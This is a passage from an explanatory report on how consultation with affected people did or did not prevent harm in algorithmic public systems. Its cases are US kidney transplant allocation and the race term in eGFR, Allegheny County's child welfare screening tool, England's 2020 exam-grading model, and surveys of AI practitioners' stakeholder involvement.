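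Other organs followed more slowly. The boundaries for hearts and livers were removed in early 2020, according to a 2021 letter from HHS, the US health department. By then, hospitals that together ran six kidney programmes had sued over the fixed-circle policy. Any new boundary takes organs away from some hospitals, which may be why a committee that wanted consensus had kept the old ones. An affected person identified the harm, but only a lawsuit about a different organ led to change.

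### A race term in the blood test

Public participation also missed a second, less visible problem. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The estimate, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate or eGFR, is normally above 90 mL/min in adults under 60. Candidates who aren't yet on dialysis start accruing waiting time once they are on the list and their eGFR is 20 or lower.

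*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the eGFR equations. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, raised the result for every Black patient by 21%, on the theory that Black people have more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16%. The adjustment made Black patients' failing kidneys look healthier than they were.

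A hypothetical Black patient is already on the waiting list, and their kidney function, calculated without the race term, falls by 2 mL/min a year.

| Date of test | eGFR without the race term | eGFR with the 16% increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 22 | 25.5 |
| January 2019 | 20 | 23.2 |
| January 2020 | 18 | 20.9 |
| January 2021 | 16 | 18.6 |

Without the term, she qualifies in January 2019, as would a white patient with the same age, sex and creatinine. With it, she waits another 17 months, until her unadjusted figure falls to 17.2, or two years if she is tested only once a year. Under the 1999 equation, the delay would be 21 months. The term could also delay a patient's referral to a specialist, and so delay her joining the list.

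The 2013 summary of public comments includes no objection to the race term, but a summary can omit comments, so someone may have raised the issue between 2004 and 2014. The closest suggestion came from one of the network's regions, which wanted candidates to receive credit from the date their kidney function first fell below 20. The committee refused because it saw no reliable way to document that date.

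People could overlook the term partly because it wasn't in the allocation rules. The rules set a threshold of 20, and a laboratory's equation determined who reached it. As late as August 2021, OPTN (2021) noted in a request for feedback that its policy allowed equations with or without the term.

This fits the prediction that participants miss harms in technical inputs, but the specialists missed the problem too. Kidney doctors on the committee knew these equations from their daily work. Laboratories printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, so a patient could see both numbers without knowing what harm the difference would do. Race also appeared openly in the 2012 proposal, whose formula for kidney quality treated a Black donor's kidney as about 20% more likely to fail. The summary of comments on that formula covers wasted kidneys and consent forms, but not race.

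Pressure to remove the race term from eGFR came later, from researchers in medicine, sociology and other fields. In 2020 two national kidney organisations set up a task force of experts and patients, which recommended a new equation the following year. OPTN banned race-based equations for transplant purposes in July 2022, about 23 years after the first one appeared.

### Giving the time back

The ban did not restore waiting time to people who had already lost it. Two committees, one for minority affairs and one for kidney transplantation, drew up a correction with a working group that included patient representatives. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) describes the process. A transplant programme looks for an old test on which a Black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. If it finds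 one, the candidate's waiting time starts on the date of that test. For example, a result of 22 that becomes 19 without the race term qualifies, but a result of 14 that becomes 11 doesn't, because it was already below 20 with the term.

The working group originally made the review voluntary because it expected large programmes to object to the work. The most common public comment was that the review should be compulsory, so that a candidate's credit wouldn't depend on which hospital had listed them. The committees agreed. Commenters also asked for programmes to notify candidates, and the committees added two rounds of letters.

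Consultation clearly changed a rule in this case, but patients were not solely responsible for the change. The comment period drew 199 responses, only 41 of them substantive, and transplant programmes sent the most.

Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient whose child had been a donor, sat on the kidney committee that co-sponsored the policy. In UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023), she says she wanted the policy to be fair to every African American affected by the old one. UNOS, the non-profit that runs the network, says she worked to make her voice heard as a patient advocate, but doesn't credit her with any particular provision. The board approved the policy unanimously in December 2022. It took effect on 5 January 2023, and programmes had a year to finish their reviews.

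### Did the correction work?

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, it covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. Programmes had credited 21,119 candidates with extra waiting time. The median credit was 1.7 years, and half of the credits were between 0.9 and 3.0 years.

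The researchers used an interrupted time series, estimating the trend in transplant rates from January 2022 until the policy began and then measuring how far the rate departed from that trend up to June 2025. The rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then declined slowly, but at the same pace as among other candidates, so the relative gain appears to have lasted.

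A design like this can't rule out that some other change in January 2023 caused the rise, but the comparison with other candidates makes that less likely. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, an earlier registry analysis by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, also found a rise for Black candidates only. It found no difference between Black and other candidates in how waitlist death rates changed.

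Moving some people up a list normally moves others down. The evaluation found no significant change for non-Black candidates, and L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University, who wasn't involved in the study, took this as a sign that the policy hadn't harmed them. That is probably a little too strong, because the confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7. Non-Black candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, so a drop of about 2.4 would have cancelled out Black candidates' entire gain. Full displacement is therefore unlikely, but some is possible. The supply of kidneys was also growing, which may have softened the effect on everyone else. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted about 10% more transplants in the year after the July 2022 ban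 than in the year before.

### Who missed out on the credit

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), which surprised Khazanchi. A separate analysis, described in Glasgow's *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (2026), found credits for 32% of Black candidates' listings. Some Black candidates had lost no waiting time, so these figures don't show that the policy missed two-thirds of the people it was meant to help. The number who lost time and got none back is unknown, because the evidence would be in the missing records.

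Obayemi and colleagues give the best indication of how large that group might be. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, UNOS had identified 274 Black candidates for review.

| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying test result on file | 104 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

So almost half of the people still waiting got nothing because the hospital had no suitable test result. Some may never have had one. A test would have proved the case of the invented patient in the earlier table only during a 17-month window, and the window is shorter for anyone whose kidneys fail faster. People who first learn of their disease when they need emergency dialysis may have no earlier tests at all. Others had tests at clinics whose records the hospital couldn't see.

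The correction therefore worked best for people who had seen doctors regularly, much as the county's housing algorithm gave higher scores to people with fuller records. In autumn 2022, some committee members had argued for leaving out patients on dialysis because their old test results would be hard to find. The committees included them anyway, and invited candidates to send in their own records. At Northwestern, dialysis blood tests were the source of data for 53% of candidates who received no credit and 33% of those who received credit.

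Hospitals probably varied in their effort too. Halfway through the first year, only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed finishing their reviews. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) proposed clearer instructions so that programmes would assess every candidate properly. Obayemi and colleagues suggest hiring staff to help patients find old results.

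## What happened when consulted systems went ahead in child welfare and exam grading?

The Participation Council told Amsterdam to stop, and the city decided that testing the model mattered more. That is only one of the ways in which a consultation can fail to prevent a harm. There are at least four:

- Nobody raises the harm.
- Somebody raises it, but the organisation doesn't believe them.
- The organisation believes them, but decides that something else matters more.
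- The organisation doesn't ask the people who would suffer the harm.

Explaining the design better may help if nobody has raised a harm, but it does nothing if the organisation has heard the warning and gone ahead anyway. A child welfare tool in Pennsylvania and the model used to grade England's exams in 2020 both went into use after a consultation, and critics accused both of unfairness.

### What the Allegheny tool predicts

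In 2017 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, received 15,768 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of any allegation of abuse or severe neglect. For the rest, about three-quarters of the total, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019).

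The score reflects how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The model uses a data system that links 21 sources, including earlier child welfare reports, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and jail bookings. It doesn't use race, though the county accepts that some other variables correlate with race.

Each child gets a score, and the highest one counts for the whole household. In a later review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says a score of 18 or more now sets the default to "investigate" if any child is under 16. A score of 12 or less sets it to "don't investigate" if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The caseworkers who investigate never see the score.

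The county had good reasons to want such a tool. Screeners could already look up most of these records, but they struggled to make sense of them all in the time they had, and different screeners gave them different weight. Researchers who used the model to score old cases found that staff had investigated 48% of the cases it rated lowest-risk and dismissed about a quarter of those it rated highest-risk. This comparison partly assumes that the model's ratings are right. But only 1% of the lowest-risk investigations led to a child's removal from home within two years, compared with about half of the highest-risk ones, so the ratings clearly had some predictive value.

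It is less clear what the score measures. Removal is a proxy for serious harm to a child, and it depends partly on what officials notice and how they judge it. The county replies that a judge makes the decision, and that both parents and children have lawyers. It also compared the scores with hospital records. Children with a score of 20 were about 21 times as likely as children with a score of 1 to go to hospital for a self-inflicted injury, though only 0.65% of those with a score of 20 did. This is fairly good evidence that the score tracks real danger, because child welfare staff don't decide who needs a hospital.

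### Whom the county asked

The county held six meetings about the project. Three early ones were for "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open community meetings, and the county invited more than 30 groups to them, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. It also gave updates to existing bodies such as its children and families advisory board.

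According to the county, feedback from these meetings influenced the project throughout. However, its account doesn't give dates or attendance, or mention any objection or change that came out of the meetings.

The purpose was largely settled early on. The county asked for proposals for predictive tools in 2014 and hired a team that autumn. The open meetings covered the work so far, the timetable and the results.

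One early decision mattered a great deal to families. In mid-2015 the project decided to score families only after somebody had reported them. Scoring every child at birth, the alternative, would have exposed far more families to the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes this option as the most promising and ethical, and the easiest to put into practice, but doesn't record who argued for it. It may have been a response to the public or the developers' own idea.

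Four months after the launch, evaluators hired by the county interviewed people from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. According to their report, quoted in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, these stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's openness. The interviewees didn't necessarily include any parents under investigation. Some parents may have come to the open meetings, but the county doesn't list them among the people it invited or interviewed.

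Families in the child welfare system were among 83 people who took part in workshops in the United States in 2018, about two years after Allegheny began using its tool. Toi Āria, a design research centre in New Zealand, ran the workshops with the university that had led the tool's development. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, the centre's report on the workshops, says participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the child welfare system.

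### The warning before launch

The philosopher Tim Dare and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill reviewed the ethics of the tool before it went live. Both were members of the consortium that won the contract to develop it, according to the 2017 report, though the county calls their review independent. Their arguments may still be right, but a reviewer from outside the consortium would have had less reason to want the project to succeed.

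The review, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, warned that a model trained on the county's records could reinforce any racial bias in them, which later became critics' main objection. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system, and bias may have caused part of that difference. Dare and Gambrill also warned that a high score could stigmatise a family, and that people can't meaningfully consent to the use of records they had no choice about creating.

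Dare and Gambrill still concluded that the county should go ahead, for two reasons. First, staff were already making these decisions, with errors and biases of their own, so it was fair to compare the tool with the staff, not with a perfect tool. Second, a high score leads to an investigation meant to help the family. They contrasted this with police stops, where biased records lead to more stops and more punishment.

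The county agreed with both arguments. It gave screeners three hours of training, restricted access to the scores, told staff that a score should never override their judgement, and commissioned two evaluations. Expert review therefore influenced how people used the tool, but the county concluded that consent and privacy were not concerns.

The comparison with existing staff is a strong argument, and data could test it. The claim that investigations help families is harder to accept without hearing from families who have been investigated.

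### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

Studies of the tool seem to contradict each other, mainly because they compare different things. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* audited a version in use in 2021. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared call screeners' decisions with what the tool alone would have recommended. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied whether the tool changed the decisions people made. The table gives the results of an earlier version of their study, as the county reports them.

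| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU | The tool's labels for Black and non-Black households | It would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households "high risk" |
| Cheng and colleagues | Screeners' decisions and the tool's recommendations | The racial gap in investigations was 11 percentage points smaller under the screeners |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners' decisions before and after the launch | Among the highest-risk reports, the racial gap in investigations fell from 10.6% to 1.8% |

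All three can be true. The tool alone would probably have produced a wide gap, and screeners alone had produced one too, but using the two together may have corrected some of the mistakes of each. According to the ACLU, some screeners disregarded a high score if they thought it mostly reflected a family's poverty. The score could also have made screeners less likely to treat a Black family more harshly than a white family with a similar history.

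The comparison group in Rittenhouse and colleagues' study was reports that staff must investigate by law, since the tool couldn't affect those decisions. A wider change in the county is therefore less likely to explain the result. But two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool.

Other studies also found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed. An evaluation commissioned by the county found a 32% fall, compared with 46% in the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. The summary in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) also reports suggestive evidence that the gap in removals had disappeared. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found a 50% fall in the gap in investigations. The trial is the most convincing of these studies because it randomised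 when screeners could use the tool, though its result may not apply exactly to Pittsburgh.

The prediction that the tool would worsen racial disparities seems to have been wrong, at least for decisions screeners made with the tool. It would probably have been right if the county had relied on the tool alone. Neither the developers nor anyone who gave that warning in 2015 could have known how screeners would behave.

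Narrowing the gap also doesn't necessarily help everyone. The first evaluation, from 2019, found that the gap in opened cases narrowed partly because staff opened more cases on white children. If an open case mostly brings help, the tool corrected a shortfall for white children. If it is mostly a burden, the county made the system fairer by placing the same burden on more white families. People who have been through the system are well placed to judge which is closer to the truth.

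### Choices that looked technical

The ACLU's audit also traced disparities to design choices that few people outside the project would have known to ask about.

One choice was to give each household the highest score of any child in it. About 15% of children score 18 or more, because each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 39% chance of reaching 18. The real figure is lower because siblings share much of their history, but larger families are still more likely to be labeled high risk. In one example from the ACLU, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but the family counts as high risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

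The county reasonably answers part of this criticism by pointing out that staff in neglect cases often can't say which child is the victim, because a parent's addiction or homelessness affects all of them. Scoring only the named child could miss the one in most danger. Family size also doesn't explain the whole racial gap, since Black households scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

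Another choice was to include variables that never expire and that a family can't change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been on juvenile probation. This was true of 27% of Black households and 9% of others in the data. The figures for ever having been in the county jail were 65% and 40%.

The ACLU retrained the model without these permanent marks, and a standard measure of its accuracy fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a child who will be removed above one who won't, so the retrained model would make about two more mistakes in every 1,000 such comparisons. Removing the marks would not have solved the problem, because the racial gap in recommended investigations in the largest households would have fallen only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

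The tool also used records of mental health and addiction treatment. The ACLU found people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used these services. Using them added between zero and three points to the score, and three points can move a family from 15 to the threshold of 18. Parents who pay for private treatment leave no such record. Families can lose out here because they have too many public records, which is the opposite of the problem in the housing study.

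The evidence is more mixed for public benefits, since the county says that receiving benefits such as food assistance lowered the score for 45% of families. But the ACLU's broader point about disability doesn't depend on benefits, and removing the treatment records also barely affected accuracy.

The most serious official challenge concerned alleged disability discrimination. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer filed a civil rights complaint alleging such discrimination for the Hackney family and filed or assisted with similar claims for two other families. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities.

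The ethical review discusses race, stigma and consent in some detail, but not disability. The county's summary of the community meetings doesn't mention disability either, though it is too brief to rule out that someone raised it.

### What parents said later, and how the county replied

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined whether agencies should use such tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people who worked in the child welfare system or had been affected by it, including 14 parents. Two workshops were for parents only, so that they could speak without a caseworker present. Most participants lived in New York or California, and they discussed predictive tools in general, so the study isn't a survey of opinion in Pittsburgh.

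Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about current tools, 19 disagreed that the tools would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Only one participant trusted child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions.

Several parents said that being investigated was itself harmful. One said that caseworkers had stripped their child naked and searched the cabinets. Another had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child. These accounts contradict the assumption that a false alarm leads only to a helpful visit. They can't show how common such treatment is, because the researchers recruited partly through an organisation for affected parents.

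Participants also named some of the problems that the ACLU later measured. A caseworker said people who have more contact with public services get reported constantly, and a parent worried about bias against people with mental illness. This is some evidence that affected people can identify harms that the ethical review left out. But it doesn't clearly show foresight, because these tools had been in use for years and journalists and academics had already criticised them publicly.

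One participant, who ran a private agency and had been in foster care, questioned what the records measured. If a family had six open cases, she said, the agency had failed to help it six times. The model treats those cases as evidence about the family. As in Amsterdam, the people affected proposed different uses for the data, such as evaluating agencies and caseworkers, or telling teachers and doctors when a family needs support and not a report.

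The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied in its 2024 review that these concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that nobody had shown the participants the evidence that such tools reduce racial gaps. That is a fair objection to the claim that the tools make racism worse, but it doesn't address the parents' complaint that investigations hurt their children, because a smaller gap between Black and white families doesn't show how investigations treat either group.

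The county's review is also selective. It doesn't mention disability or the ACLU's audit, and it lists the paper by Cheng and colleagues among its references without discussing the paper's main finding. The ACLU asked the county for comments twice in early 2023 but had received none by the time it published.

Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that developed the tool, has also defended it. In a 2019 press release included in Lipton's public records request, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, she said the tool could support decisions that reduce racial disparities. Later studies mostly support her on this point. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still presents the tool as in use on its web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and says it has helped other places consider similar ones.

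### Which failure was it in Allegheny?

Before the child welfare tool launched, reviewers warned about racial disparity, but the county decided that a more accurate tool was worth the risk. On the evidence so far, that decision was defensible, although much of the credit belongs to screeners who didn't always follow the tool.

For the harm caused by the investigation itself, the most likely failure is instead that the county didn't ask the people who would be harmed. Its description of its consultation covers funders, courts, service providers and advocates, but gives no sign that it sought out parents who had been investigated. When other researchers did ask such parents, the county didn't believe their concerns applied.

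Nobody seems to have raised the possible harm to disabled people. That may well be because the county didn't ask the right people, since a parent in treatment for depression would have had an obvious reason to question the use of treatment records. To hear that objection, the county would have had to recruit such parents and tell them which records the model used.

### How Ofqual's model set grades

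England's exam regulator, Ofqual, consulted far more people. The government cancelled exams in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A-levels, which they take at about 18 and which decide most university places. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest.

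Ofqual worried that some teachers would grade more generously than others, so its model relied mainly on each school's past results. In an invented example, 60 pupils at a school took A-level history over the previous three years, and 20 are taking it in 2020.

| Grade | Share of past pupils | Teachers' grades in 2020 | Model's grades in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 3 | 1 |
| A | 20% | 6 | 4 |
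| B | 40% | 7 | 8 |
| C | 25% | 4 | 5 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 2 |

The model gives the 20 pupils the same spread of grades as the past pupils and assigns them in the order of the teachers' ranking. The top pupil keeps an A*, but the second and third drop to an A. The bottom two get a D because one past pupil in ten did, even though their teachers thought nobody in the class was that weak. In all, 11 of the 20 get a lower grade than their teachers proposed.

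The real model also adjusted the spread of grades if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than past pupils had. This helped a strong class much more than it helped one outstanding pupil in a school that rarely got top grades.

Past results are a poor guide to grades in small classes. Suppose 5% of pupils at a school would earn an A*, and four pupils take Latin each year. There is a 54% chance that none of the 12 pupils from the previous three years got one, and a prediction based on their results would then give nobody an A* this year. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, the statistical model for classes of more than about 15, and a combination of the two for classes in between.

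Relying more on teachers' grades for small classes made sense statistically, but it treated pupils unequally. Those grades were higher on average than past results, so pupils in small classes tended to gain. Private schools have more small classes than state schools.

### A fortnight's consultation

The consultation ran from 15 to 29 April 2020 and was open to everyone with an interest, as FE News (2020) reported. The main document was 68 pages long, and Ofqual published a review of research on equality alongside it. Pupils, parents, teachers and organisations sent more than 12,000 responses. The people affected had a chance to comment, but two weeks during a lockdown is not long for a 17-year-old to work through 68 pages.

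Some responses were mainly about procedure. In its *Consultation response* (2020), the exam board AQA strongly agreed with collecting teachers' grades and rankings, and asked for guidance on what evidence schools should keep. This was a sensible request from an organisation that had to run the system, but it wasn't about which pupils would lose out.

Ofqual acted on some issues quickly. According to its *Consultation decisions* (2020), its board settled two questions on 4 May, five days after the consultation closed: whether younger pupils could receive a grade, and how to grade private candidates, who enter exams without attending a school. The second was a serious fairness problem that was obvious in advance, because a private candidate with no teacher to vouch for them could easily end up with no grade.

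The bigger problem was also easy to see. If a school had recently improved, its old results would hold back its current pupils. Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) lists the subjects on which it made decisions after the consultation, including whether to take account of a school's "trajectory" (whether its results had been improving) and whether to correct for bias in teachers' grades. Ofqual decided not to adjust for trajectory because it considered past improvement an unreliable guide to the next year's results and wanted grades to be comparable with those of earlier years.

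The reasoning has some merit, because a model that rewarded every school with rising results would also reward some that had only been lucky for two years. But following it disadvantaged pupils who could not show that they were better than their school's record.

Respondents could not check the model's details because Ofqual had not yet chosen a final version. In April, nobody outside Ofqual could work out how many private and state pupils would be in classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades. The full technical account appeared only on the day of the A-level results. Experts also struggled to get involved. The Royal Statistical Society offered two of its members as advisers, but objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted them to sign.

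In July the House of Commons Education Committee warned that the model might penalise pupils at improving schools and pupils from disadvantaged groups, and urged Ofqual to publish it in time for others to examine it.

### The results and the withdrawal

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers proposed. Compared with 2019, the share of entries awarded an A or A* rose by nearly five percentage points at private schools and by about two at comprehensives, the most common type of state school. The rule for small classes explains part of that difference, but private schools also already had more pupils close to the top grades.

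Pupils lost university places and protested in the streets. On 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual and the government withdrew the model. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. GCSE pupils got their results on the same basis later that week.

Withdrawing the model removed one kind of unfairness but left the one it was meant to prevent, because pupils with strict teachers now competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had graded generously. A-level grades also rose far above those of previous years.

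Ofqual had identified the harm to pupils at improving schools before anyone replied to the consultation, and decided that other considerations outweighed it. More responses or a more representative set of respondents would therefore probably not have changed the decision. The advantage for small classes is closer to a harm that nobody raised in time. Respondents might have spotted it in April if Ofqual had given them the cut-offs and a table of class sizes by type of school.

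The argument about improving schools changed little between May, when it concerned hypothetical pupils, and August, when real pupils could see which grades they had lost.

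## How often are affected people involved, and what does the law require?

Ofqual and Allegheny County held public consultations, but most companies that build AI systems seem to do much less. The most detailed figures come from Kallina and colleagues, who surveyed 130 people working on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

### What practitioners report

Each respondent answered most of the questions about one system they had worked on, so the answers describe practice rather than ideals. The table shows how many respondents expected their system to affect each group, and how many of those had involved that group. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

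| Group | Practitioners who expected their system to affect it | Of these, how many involved it |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 97 of 130 (75%) | 60 (62%) |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 42 of 130 (32%) | 6 (14%) |
| The general public | 37 of 130 (28%) | 3 (8%) |

Of the 130 practitioners, 14 (11%) involved affected non-users and 4% involved the public. Eight of those 14 had not said that their system would affect any non-users, so some of them may have misunderstood a question.

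In a survey by Kallina and colleagues, practitioners who expected their system to affect non-users left them out of 36 of 42 projects. They involved non-users in 14% of cases, compared with 9% for other practitioners. The paper concludes that a system's expected impact on a group has no bearing on whether developers involve it, but the survey is too small to show that, because the true gap could be as large as 17 percentage points.

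Outsiders who took part usually saw something close to finished. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said most outside contact came late. None of the ten had worked out a system's purpose with its users or with affected non-users. Managers usually set the purpose, and three interviewees then used outside opinions to check whether it was worth pursuing.

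A usability test of the supermarket's hiring tool, for example, would involve recruiters but not the former carer who could object to the use of gaps in work history.

The reasons for involving people also differ between guidance and practice. Of the 29 organisations whose guidance Kallina and colleagues reviewed, 26 wanted participation to shift some power over decisions, slightly more than the number that hoped to anticipate risks. Among practitioners, 58% wanted to understand people's needs and 48% wanted a product that was easier to use, but only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. A company can therefore truthfully say it involves stakeholders while doing little of what the guidance recommends.

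The sample has several weaknesses. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a paid-survey website that had no way to select AI practitioners directly. Of all respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and more than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. The figures on involvement could be too low because a junior developer may not know that a colleague interviewed affected people before the project began. They could also be too high, since the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who cared about it.

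Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a much larger review of 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Studies from before 2022 contain little evidence that companies involved users in responsible AI work, even where staff thought they should. Since 2023, more studies have described users helping with testing, audits and red teaming. But the companies mostly hear from users through staff such as user researchers, and after settling the main features.

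Deng and colleagues name users, specialists in the field, and workers who label data as the outside groups that companies involve most often. People who are affected by a system but don't use it are not among them. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so it misses the past year. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

### Projects that call themselves participatory

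Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system.

| What participants did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influenced the model, for example its inputs or decision threshold | 8 |
| Took part from beginning to end | 3 |
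| Could decide against using AI | 0 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers searched for papers about designing AI, so they probably missed projects whose participants rejected AI at the start. The row about the model is more worrying for fairness because nine out of ten of the reviewed projects gave participants no say over inputs, the subject of people's most specific warnings in Amsterdam and in the housing study.

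Project leaders also chose the participants in 74 of the 80 cases. In interviews, some leaders described scaling back their plans. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. Another, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, had started with the people who were easiest to contact and left out those the system was supposed to benefit.

Some projects used stand-ins for affected people. One company asked employees who came from the same background as the people it wanted to reach. Such employees may well remember growing up on benefits, but they have no recent experience of waiting for a payment, and they depend on the company for a salary. The company would get some of the affected people's local knowledge but little of their independence.

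Other projects, like the food charity's, asked people to train a model that would vote on their behalf. An interviewee who had done this found that many people's priorities changed during the exercise. Someone might at first care only about resources close to home, and later wonder whether poverty should count for more. A model trained on the early answers would keep voting based on an opinion the person no longer held.

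### Why companies resist the findings

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people about public participation, nine of them at companies that develop AI. Most could name methods they had heard of, but few could describe a project of their own. Many had agreed to talk because the subject interested them, which probably made them more likely than their colleagues to know of projects. Participation was therefore probably rare at these companies, though some interviewees may have been reluctant to discuss their employer's work. The interviews ended in January 2023, and several companies have since asked the public how their models should behave.

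Interviewees described several obstacles: participation took time and money, its value was hard to measure, and few of their colleagues knew how to work with community groups. Responsibility for it was often unclear, and someone who took it on could end up working against the company's priorities without reward.

There was also pressure to get particular answers, which a bigger budget would not have removed. One person told Groves and colleagues about an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. An engineer in the study by Kallina and colleagues described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same engineer had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said managers responded only to the danger of bad publicity.

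Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee said that "people are managing egos and careers". For example, a manager who has promised a product for the spring has personal reasons to resist hearing that it should be a different product.

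These accounts come from a handful of people, so they can't show how often companies suppress a warning. In the larger survey, 23% named their company's attitude as an obstacle. The accounts are still a reason to be cautious about published reports of what participants foresaw. If staff had to come back with acceptable answers, the report would list fewer harms than participants named, and a reader might wrongly conclude that participants had little to say.

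### Consultation as cover

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) worry that companies will use participation to make their products look legitimate without sharing any power. They call this "participation-washing" and distinguish three things that people call participation. The first is unpaid or badly paid work, such as labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots, which also produce training data. The second is consultation, usually brief and on the organisation's terms. The third, which they call participation as justice, is a long partnership that benefits both sides.

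A person who solves a puzzle improves a model without having any say in what it is for. Counting millions of such people as participants would be misleading, and solving puzzles gives them no way to warn about unfairness. Consultation is harder to classify, because a short meeting can produce a real warning and also give the organisation something to boast about. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the attitude was "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

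Sloane and colleagues argue from examples, many from fields such as city planning and international development, and don't measure how common the problem is in AI. Amsterdam is a fairly clear case. Its Participation Council asked the city to stop developing Smart Check, but the city later described citizen participation as crucial to the system's development.

Delgado and colleagues argue that a weak form of participation can crowd out a better one, though some of the researchers they interviewed thought any participation was an improvement. The interviewees have a point when the aim is to find harms. Sessions in the housing study lasted less than two hours on average, yet they revealed a serious problem with the data. Token consultation does damage when an organisation treats attendance as approval. The organisation could avoid this by publishing participants' warnings without claiming their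 support.

### Pay, panels, replies and vetoes

Critics and defenders of participation have suggested several ways to make it less one-sided, the simplest of which is to pay people. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking participants for consent, letting them opt out and paying them. At the housing study's rate of $60 a session, interviews with 20 welfare applicants would cost $1,200 in fees, plus a larger amount for staff time and recruitment. By comparison, Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check. Payment makes it easier for poorer people to attend, but it gives them no influence over what happens afterwards.

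A standing panel could help with that. Its members have time to learn how a system works, and can ask a year later what became of their advice. Patients have a stronger role in US kidney allocation, where they sit on the board. However, a panel that meets for years may come to think like the organisation it advises. Its members can also all overlook the same thing, as Amsterdam's Participation Council seems to have done with parents.

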